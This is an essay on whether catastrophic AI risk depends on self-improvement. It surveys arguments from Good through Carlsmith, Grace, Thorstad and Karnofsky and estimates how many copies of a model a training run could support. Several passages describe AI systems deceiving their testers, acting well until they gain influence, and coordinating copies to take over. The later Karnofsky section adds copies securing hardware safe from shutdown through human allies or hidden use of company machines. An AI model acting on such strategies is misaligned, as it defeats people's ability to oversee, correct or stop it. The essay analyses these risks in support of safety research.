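# Catastrophic AI risk without self-improvement

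## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

Self-improvement means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes its own weights, code or training and becomes more capable as a result. Since the 1960s, many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have relied on this step. In these arguments, a machine about as capable as its designers redesigns itself, the improved machine does the same, and people soon face a machine they can neither understand nor stop. AI companies in 2026 instead train a model, sell access to it, and train another some months later, with their existing models doing a growing share of the work. Whether the catastrophe arguments still hold for these systems depends a good deal on what counts as self-improvement.

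### Weights, training and running a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In later rounds, they reward the model for solving problems or following instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes the result as a frozen-parameter model, meaning that the weights stop changing when training stops.

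Inference means running the finished model, which turns an input into an output without changing the model's weights. A chatbot that seems to learn a user's name has only had the name added to its input. Ordinary software around the model lets it search the web, run code, save files or start more copies of itself.

A fixed system is one that cannot meaningfully improve its own weights or training, though people or the system itself can still copy it, run it for longer and connect it to tools.

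### What a fixed system can still do

A fixed model can still do more if it is copied. A model is a file, so running a second instance requires only more hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy can include the memory state as well as the weights, so a thousand copies can start work with the same material already in memory. Copying doesn't make any single copy more capable, but Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would be superhuman collectively. Human organisations get much of their strength from members who know different things, and how much identical copies gain from working together is still an open research question.

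A model can also give better answers with more time, without any change to its weights. It can write out intermediate reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best one. It can use a program to do arithmetic or run a simulation with superhuman precision.

A model that keeps notes is hard to classify. Suppose it writes down what worked, saves a useful program, and reads both the next time it faces a similar task. Its performance rises from month to month, but its weights don't change. Genewein and colleagues class this as a kind of recursive improvement. They call it "memetic", by analogy with human culture, and distinguish it from "genetic" improvement, which changes the system's code and design, and "cooperative" improvement, which works through division of labour. On the definition above, a system that keeps notes is still fixed. That is partly a choice of words, and notes might still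 add a lot to what a system can do. Genewein and colleagues credit culture, far more than genes, with the recent growth in what humans can do.

An AI system whose weights never change also becomes cheaper to run as other people improve chips and software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that held, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and roughly $15,000 in eight. The trend may well slow down, but a small firm might still eventually be able to run a system in quantities that only a government could afford now.

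In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic considers a scenario in which model capabilities stay at their mid-2026 level, and predicts major changes in the world anyway. Its example is from computer security, where the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the hard part of defence shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic doubts that progress will stall, but the example doesn't depend on whether it does.

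### From Good to Drexler

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby. People would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

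The most widely quoted version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* also reprints that proviso.

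Good's argument does not require a machine to alter itself. The better machine could be a separate one, built in a factory by people following the first machine's drawings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technology that need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. The weak point in the argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better one does not establish how much better it will be, or how much harder the design after that will be.

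Good's 1962 essay briefly mentioned a machine that improves itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea much further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in work from 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky also wrote about a "seed AI", which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains as a system that improves its capacity to make improvements, as well as its performance on tasks. One of his examples is a program that tries to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. If the program itself uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and have a better memory for working on the next problem.

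Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, again distinguished the recursive improvement of AI technology from an agent (a system that pursues goals of its own over time) changing itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI research consists of tasks, and that AI can speed up the making of AI by automating them. This improvement is spread across many tools, companies and people. It doesn't require an agent to change itself, and Drexler held that self-transforming agents have no natural role in the process. He still saw risks, including that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he wrote that the world is in the early stages of this kind of improvement.

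*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes a population of AIs that design the next generation together, rather than a single AI editing itself, and calls this process "intelligence recursion". In its account the AIs work autonomously, whereas Drexler thought that human oversight need not slow the process down.

### Four things under one name

As Cunningham and colleagues complain, people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026, "We are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to an AI improving its own files and to an AI building an entirely new system, even if the gains soon taper off. In this broader sense, recursive self-improvement arguably began years ago, when researchers first used machine learning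 to find better ways of training neural networks. Four things need separate names: a system editing itself, AI-assisted research, automated AI research, and self-sustaining acceleration.

A system that edits itself may contribute nothing to research. A compiler, which turns human-written code into machine instructions, can become faster by compiling its own source code, but repeating the process brings no further speedup. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a borderline case. It reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself, so in a sense its own play improved its weights. But people wrote the training procedure and AlphaZero could not alter it, which makes this ordinary training with an unusual source of data.

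In AI-assisted research, people set the direction and AI systems do part of the work, which can be a very large part. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. People still chose which problems mattered and which results to trust, and Anthropic reported that Claude was far behind skilled humans in that kind of judgement. A high share of the code is therefore weak evidence that research is close to running without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that rising AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained cycle, in which the gains from each round add to the capacity for the next.

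Automated AI research is research that AI systems could do without people, at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Cunningham and colleagues call this property automatability, and note that companies might keep employing human researchers even once AI systems could replace them, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

Automation also does not guarantee faster progress, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI could face the same increasing difficulty, or spend its time waiting for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good on this point.

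Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay constant. Whether it occurs depends on how much each gain in capability contributes to the next, which Cunningham and colleagues express as a formal condition. An intelligence explosion is a stronger claim, which in their models means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. A real acceleration could end long before that.

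Self-sustaining acceleration and full automation could each, in principle, arrive without the other. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require it to be zero, so acceleration could arrive while people are still doing work that no machine can do.

### Why a system might not improve itself

There are at least four reasons why a very capable system might not improve itself, and they have different consequences.

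An AI system may be unable to improve itself directly, because no person or model can look through billions of weights and pick out the ones to change for better judgement. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, on the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, says that self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed for it, including neural networks. There are also theoretical limits. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues note that such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself and runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove. But human engineers can't read the weights either, and they still regularly build better models by preparing data, running training and testing the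 result. A model with enough skill and enough chips could do the same.

A developer or government may also bar an AI system from improving itself. A developer can deny a model access to the weights and the training hardware, and a government can cap how far capabilities may go. Genewein and colleagues include deliberate slowdown among the possible brakes on AI progress, but add that commercial pressure and international rivalry could override it. These limits also work only where someone enforces them. If a copy of the model ends up on hardware the developer doesn't control, the developer can no longer enforce its rules on that copy.

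A third possibility is that the system does not want to create a more capable one. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This assumes that the original machine would regard the enlarged one as the same machine with the same aims. If it would not, it would be reluctant to improve itself too, which is roughly what the legal scholar Peter Salib argues. Such reluctance protects people only while the system has these aims and acts on them.

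Finally, people may do the improving instead, as is the case for much of what happens at AI companies now. Inability, prohibition and reluctance all hold improvement back, but when people do the work, each model may be fixed and still be replaced by a stronger one within the year. This difference matters a lot for an argument about how capable AI will be in five years, because improvement by people gives no reason to expect a ceiling, but it hardly matters for an argument about what a single system could do once it is running.

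### Mathematics in 2026

Superhuman capability means performance above that of the best human experts, and any use of the term should specify whether it applies to one domain or many. AlphaZero was superhuman at three board games but could not do anything else. Mathematics is a far richer domain, and in 2026 AI systems produced results there that human experts had not reached.

Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results produced by AI. AI runs proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI each produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain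 logic problems. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many with proofs that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues treat all of these as runs of today's models, which are expensive now but may eventually cost perhaps a few dollars each. They don't describe any model editing itself to produce these results.

People still directed model training that year. At Anthropic, humans supplied the goals and chose the problems. In September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems therefore became superhuman in at least one demanding domain without editing themselves and without fully automated AI research.

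AI's progress in mathematics involved AI-assisted research. Models wrote much of the code at the companies that built the next models, and no one can tell from the record how far AI would have come in mathematics without that help. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI progress because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, whatever produced it. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of a comparable test for general ability above the human level among the things that could stall further progress.

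## What self-improvement adds to the argument for catastrophe

Good expected an intelligence explosion, but he did not argue that it would end in disaster. Yudkowsky did, and so did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. In numbered form it runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an AI system that is about as good as they are at designing AI.
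2. The system will improve itself, and each improvement will make it better at finding the next one.
3. This will continue until the system far surpasses humans in almost every field.
4. It will happen too fast for any rival system, company or government to catch up or step in.
5. The system will probably have goals that conflict with ours, because intelligence does not bring good goals with it and nobody knows how to instil them reliably.
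6. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering, so it will take control away from them.

Premise 5 draws on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. Premise 6 draws on an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Both premises could be true of a system that never changes. Premise 2 introduces self-improvement, and premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on it.

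Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). As the system gets smarter, it supplies more of the effort itself. Bostrom calls the point where most of the inputs come from the AI "crossover", according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject. After crossover, each gain in intelligence speeds up further growth unless recalcitrance rises to match. In one of Bostrom's models, cited by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

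Self-improvement adds very high capability, speed, a decisive lead for one system, and a machine that its makers no longer understand to the argument for catastrophe. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, grants that catastrophe does not require self-improvement, since humans might build dangerous superintelligent systems without help from AI. But he adds that in most accounts it contributes substantially to the risk. Without self-improvement, the argument can still hold but be much less probable.

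### Very high capability

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to a system more capable than a large human organisation. Recursive improvement is only one of them. The others are scaling (putting more computing power behind AI), a new paradigm (a different way of building it), and collectives of many systems that work together. Several of the four could happen at once.

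Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by a factor of 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. If the trends held for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

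Without the gains from algorithms, where AI systems could most directly help to improve AI, the other two trends, growing investment and cheaper hardware, still multiply to a factor of 3.75 a year, or about 550,000 over the decade. If investment also stopped growing, cheaper hardware alone would give a factor of about 58 over the decade. Where the outcome falls in this range depends more on investment than on AI's ability to improve itself.

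These figures measure computation, not ability, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute may produce either linear or exponential gains in capability. AlphaZero and the mathematical results of 2026 show that a system can become superhuman in a single domain without editing itself. The case for superhuman capability in nearly every domain is more speculative, because nobody has built such a system by any method.

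New paradigms are harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A breakthrough could still happen, but it would be odd to rely on one.

Many AI systems together may be able to cause a catastrophe even if no single one is very capable. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this possibility "supernumerosity" in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and suggest that strategic competition between these AIs and people could end in destruction. How far numbers can make up for limited individual capability depends partly on how many copies the available chips can run. Their general argument has two premises: AI systems will become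 extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Self-improvement is one of several reasons they give for the first premise.

### Speed

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the deadly potential of self-improvement to speed. In its scenario, a system finds basic improvements to its own algorithms and becomes superintelligent in every domain within weeks, while safety measures go out of date faster than people can replace them. It then attacks infrastructure worldwide and releases several bioweapons within hours. Decision-makers would need days or weeks just to understand the threat.

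This scenario conflates how fast a system becomes more capable with how fast it acts. Only the growth in capability involves self-improvement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and modern processors, which run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times as fast. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since a large model performs a vast number of operations for every word it produces. Still, a system that doesn't improve itself could also carry out an attack in hours if it had the right skills and access.

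Capability can also jump without any feedback loop. One way is a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has far more computing power than current methods can use well. Whoever finds a better method can then run it on a huge scale almost at once. The LessWrong wiki lists this as one reason to expect abrupt jumps, and also includes the economist Robin Hanson's opposing view that improvements mostly accumulate slowly.

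A third source of speed is technological progress in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions, with no software feedback loop, no further growth in computing power, and slower gains from algorithms. They count new bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers of such a decade.

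A century of progress in a decade would be fast enough to overwhelm most legislatures, but it is much slower than a leap that takes weeks. If self-improvement is impossible, AI is much less likely to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability before anyone can respond, and none of these substitutes fully restores that likelihood. They do show that people could still have dangerously little time.

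### A decisive lead for one system

In Bostrom's account, explosive growth turns a small head start into an unbeatable one. If capability doubles every few weeks, a project that is three months ahead may be able to dominate all its rivals. With slower growth, the same lead may give it little advantage.

Carlsmith uses "take-off" for the transition from some level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and he distinguishes five ideas about it that people often combine. A take-off can be fast, discontinuous (much faster than past trends predicted), or concentrated (one actor ends up far ahead of the others). It may also be driven by an intelligence explosion or by a single system that repeatedly improves itself. These can occur separately, so a fast take-off might be widely shared, and Carlsmith assumes none of the five.

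His argument doesn't need a dominant AI system because he defines the danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one system or to many. He points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or country rules the world.

The argument is harder to make without a decisive lead, though, because a system that tries to seize power in a world of comparable systems has well-equipped opponents, and some of them may be AIs that do what people intended. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and he worries most about the case where basically all of the most capable systems are misaligned and also drive most scientific and economic growth. So the argument needs a reason why so many systems would share the same fault. One possible reason is that many developers use the same flawed training methods. Another is that many of the systems are copies of a single model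 and so have the same faults. But systems with the same faults may still have different aims, and many misaligned systems might obstruct each other as much as they obstruct people.

### Loss of human understanding

A program that rewrites itself thousands of times may become something its designers wouldn't recognise. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger expect a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and align than one that doesn't improve itself. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

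Ordinary training already produces AI systems that nobody understands, even without self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger recall that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky's best guess was an AI that would look small, clean and well understood compared with the products of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Its developers, unlike those of today's models, would have understood it fairly well at first, then lost that understanding as the system changed itself.

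A fixed system has one safety advantage, which is that researchers can test the same weights repeatedly. When a system rewrites itself, earlier tests become unreliable. Deception, which Carlsmith discusses, limits this advantage. A strategically aware system could work out what its testers want to see and behave well until it has more influence, in which case repeated tests would give the same misleadingly reassuring results.

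### Carlsmith's premises without self-improvement

Carlsmith's argument shows how much of the case for catastrophe remains without self-improvement. It covers the period up to 2070 and has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. The systems also make and execute plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Self-improvement might bring this forward, but the premise demands superhuman capability only in some domains.
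2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Profit, national power and the hope of curing diseases are enough.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy. This is a claim about training and testing.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do serious harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage between them. A fixed system could do this if it met circumstances that its developers had not tested.
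5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Here self-improvement would make the most difference.
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is largely a question of values.

Carlsmith illustrates the middle premises with an analogy. Suppose scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and get them to work by offering food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for their clients. When a pandemic breaks out or a rival starts using its own chimps, it becomes increasingly hard to deny them influence over the outside world. Eventually some of the chimps, though none has made itself any cleverer, realize that they could get more food by taking charge.

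Researchers can look for early signs of the conditions this argument depends on in models that never change themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as more specific claims. One concerns situational awareness, meaning that an AI system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He called the result highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. These numbers are averages over futures with and without AI self-improvement. Someone who is certain that self-improvement will never happen should therefore lower the figure for premise 5, and perhaps premise 1, and leave the rest roughly unchanged. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable". Besides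 the skill to improve itself, a system might need chips, data and slow trial and error in the real world to become more capable.

### Grace's outline

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reduces the usual argument to three steps. First, superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, are likely to have goals. Second, achieving those goals would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

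In Grace's outline, an intelligence explosion is an optional part of the third step, because two of the three ways of reaching the conclusion do not require one. AI systems might destroy humanity quickly, either because they are already extremely good at technology and strategy or because they become so in an intelligence explosion. Or they might gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future.

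The first step of the argument depends on self-improvement in a less obvious way. One reason to expect AI systems to have goals is the "coherence argument", on which an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards and so has a reason to make them consistent. As Grace notes, this is an argument for some pressure on the system to modify itself. A fixed system can't do much of that. The argument may be weak in any case. In one of her examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and corrects it by valuing them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

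If AI systems can't modify themselves, the only reasons to expect them to pursue goals are that training may produce this behaviour and that customers want it. Training and customer demand may well favour systems that are not relentless maximisers. Grace imagines an AI that helps make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting much as a good manager would, without wanting to convert the universe to that purpose. Such a system would not try to make itself more single-minded, so whether it is dangerous depends on what its developers build next.

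Grace's other objections apply whether or not AI systems improve themselves. One is that a model that learns human values as accurately as image models learn human faces might come close enough for the future to go well. If that is right, premise 5 of the classical argument and Carlsmith's third premise are both doubtful.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad disputes premises 2 and 3 of the classical argument. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained, accelerating growth.

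The claim that intelligence could increase a thousandfold within months is very strong. Such an increase would take almost 350 years if intelligence grew by 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. To produce it in months, most models use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 projected the accelerating trend to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion.

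He gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and showing that an explosion is physically possible falls well short of that. The second is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. The third is bottlenecks, since progress depends on several inputs and the slowest can hold back the rest. The fourth is physical limits on hardware.

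Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. If hardware capacity doubles every two years for half a century, it grows by a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad finds it hard to see in what useful sense AI systems could have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical defences don't meet this burden. David Chalmers's defence, for example, relies on the idea that a more intelligent machine is proportionately better at designing its successor. That may not hold if ideas get harder to find or, in Bostrom's terms, if recalcitrance rises.

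These are good reasons to doubt unlimited growth, and Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They expect growth in any finite system to bend into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI. Catastrophe doesn't require unlimited growth, however. Human population growth slowed, but on Thorstad's own figures the population will have multiplied nearly seven times first. An acceleration in AI could flatten early, or only after machines had become much more capable than people.

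If Thorstad is right, the classical argument no longer explains how AI would gain overwhelming capability and a decisive lead, and Grace's outline loses the intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's six premises remain, because none refers to accelerating growth. Supernumerosity, Grace's gradual accumulation of power, and the use of capable AI by people who want to do harm also remain. Some of these arguments are still weakened, because if ability grows slowly compared with computing power, scaling will also yield less than expected, whether humans or AIs do the work. That would delay human-level AI or keep AI from advancing much beyond that level, but threat models that need only human-level systems could still apply.

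### What Soares and Yudkowsky think it adds

Soares and Bensinger, who belong to Yudkowsky's circle, wrote in 2022 that MIRI had talked about recursive self-improvement mainly as a simple way to show that a sufficiently smart system would far surpass humans, rather than to predict a seed AI. They say that MIRI was arguing with people who thought that AI could not get far beyond humans, or that it could do so without disturbing normal economic growth.

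They still consider that argument sound. Deep learning changed their minds about the order of events, because it suggested that people might "fumble their way" to extremely capable systems before those systems did much self-improvement. An early system with a messy enough mind might even master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood how its own mind worked.

A commenter on their essay disputes the history, arguing that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, intended to build a seed AI, so self-improvement was central to its plans and not just a debating point. The commenter's evidence is fairly persuasive, and includes Yudkowsky's joking description of the institute in 2011 as one for "Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". It weakens the essay as a history of MIRI more than it weakens the claim that catastrophe could come first.

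Yudkowsky and Soares took the same position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says that the speed of take-off "doesn't affect the outcome", though the possibility of a fast one is a reason to act soon. Another page, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, says that AI development could get out of control once AI systems can automate all AI research, possibly inside a laboratory and with no warning to the outside world. For Yudkowsky and Soares, feedback mostly affects how much time and warning people get.

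In *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier complained that the book barely explains the intelligence explosion even though everything else depends on it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's disaster scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until well after humanity has lost power. Collier then withdrew her strongest wording in a comment on his post, but still argued that the scenario makes sense only if the first AI with general, human-like ability differs radically from the systems before it.

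Their underlying disagreement is about the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligent system. A sudden leap would explain the claim, since experience with weaker systems might be little help with the new one. Harms gives a different reason, which he illustrates by comparing the attempt to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft, but if the mission fails, nobody is left to launch another. In his view, a leap would make the attempt harder, but humanity would get only one try even if AI had improved gradually.

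## Takeover by many copies of a system that never improves

An AI system that never improves itself might still take power from humanity if enough copies of it worked together. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks AIs of roughly human ability could defeat us because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. He accepts that an AI with what Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers", such as skill at strategy and persuasion far beyond any human's, would also be dangerous.

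Karnofsky asks who would win if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He sets aside the question of why the AIs would attack. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if this would worry us, a similar number of AIs without bodies should worry us too.

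### How many workers one training run buys

Whether AIs could outnumber people depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it for a day, so a company with enough chips to train a model can then use them to run a great many copies. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computation could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts that number of copies at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

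A similar calculation for today's language models gives a much smaller number. These models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has N weights and its developers train it on D tokens. To process one token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training repeats that step and adds another, about twice as expensive, that works out how to adjust every weight. So training costs about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total, and the same computation would let the finished model process

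6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out, because a model with twice as many weights takes twice as much computation to train and twice as much to run. If D is 30 trillion, the amount of computation used in training is enough to run the model for 90 trillion tokens. An AI worker that processes 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time working year, uses 72 million tokens. Dividing 90 trillion by 72 million gives 1.25 million worker-years.

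That is one worker for every 4,000 people of working age, and fewer people than serve in the US armed forces and reserves. Karnofsky's copies run day and night, so his estimate is equivalent to about 1.4 billion workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, about 1,100 times as many. The difference comes from his assumption about how much computing power training would take compared with running the trained system. If each copy ran at 10 tokens a second, his figure would require a training set of about 33 quadrillion tokens.

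### What the estimate leaves out

Both calculations use the training computation only once, but the company would still have the chips afterwards. If training took three months, the same chips could support about five million full-time workers for as long as the company kept the chips running. The company probably has other chips too, and the AIs could earn money to rent more. Running costs are also falling, and if they fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same spending would reach Karnofsky's figure in about five years. Karnofsky adds that the AIs could look for ways to run themselves more cheaply. That is close to self-improvement, although it adds copies without making any of them more capable.

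Other omissions make the number too high. Models use computation to read as well as to write, so a worker that consults long documents would use up its tokens quickly. Chips also tend to generate text less efficiently than they train models. Ten tokens a second is also a guess. If hard work takes 100 tokens a second, because the model needs long reasoning or many attempts, the budget covers only 125,000 worker-years. If the extra tokens instead mean that each worker thinks ten times as fast, the total amount of work is unchanged, and in a conflict faster workers might be more useful than more workers.

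The biggest assumption is that 72 million tokens are worth a year of skilled human work. Karnofsky stipulates this by supposing that the AI can do anything a person working remotely can do. That doesn't include physical work such as repairing a power line. If a real system can't do some essential part of a plan, a million copies of it may not be able to either.

### What a takeover would require

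To take over, the copies would need shared aims that conflict with ours, control of money and hardware, a way to avoid correction, and eventually a way to manage without human labour. A takeover fails if any of these is missing. Critics often object that AI risk scenarios are unlikely because they depend on a long chain of necessary events.

Kaj Sotala replies in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that each event could happen in several ways, so blocking one way isn't enough to prevent it. An AI might gain a decisive advantage through a hardware overhang, through machines that design faster machines, through an intelligence explosion, or because people gradually hand over more and more work. The hardware overhang and the gradual handover don't require self-improvement.

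In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala argues that an AI doesn't have to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous. It needs only certain "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How much skill it needs depends on the world's defences. In one extreme case it needs no superhuman skill, because anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

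Every route to a deliberate takeover requires AIs with the wrong aims. If such AIs are unlikely, having many routes helps the argument less.

### Shared aims

Copies of a model have the same weights, so a harmful goal acquired in training is present in all of them. A human conspirator has to recruit others and may approach the wrong person. Copies could skip much of this recruiting, and Karnofsky thinks they would have little trouble communicating, even if only by email.

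Even so, copies with identical weights can have conflicting goals. If a model's goal is to finish its current task or keep itself running, each copy has a different goal. Two copies that work for rival companies might oppose each other. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the AIs coordinate.

Copies also share weaknesses. A test that shows one copy is dangerous shows that the whole model is, and a deception that works on one will probably work on many. If the copies share a mistaken belief, none is well placed to correct the others. So a million copies may be easier to unite than a million people, but also easier to defeat once somebody finds a common weakness. That helps only if somebody finds it in time, which is hard if the copies can tell a test from real use, and harder if people also become less able to monitor the copies' reasoning.

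### Resources and correction

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs start on servers owned by people who can switch them off. He argues that they would need computers and property safe from shutdown, which human allies might hold for them. Or they might keep using a company's machines while its staff believed nothing was wrong. He expects the AIs to behave well most of the time and wait for a good opportunity, much as people in many revolutions have avoided isolated, hopeless attacks.

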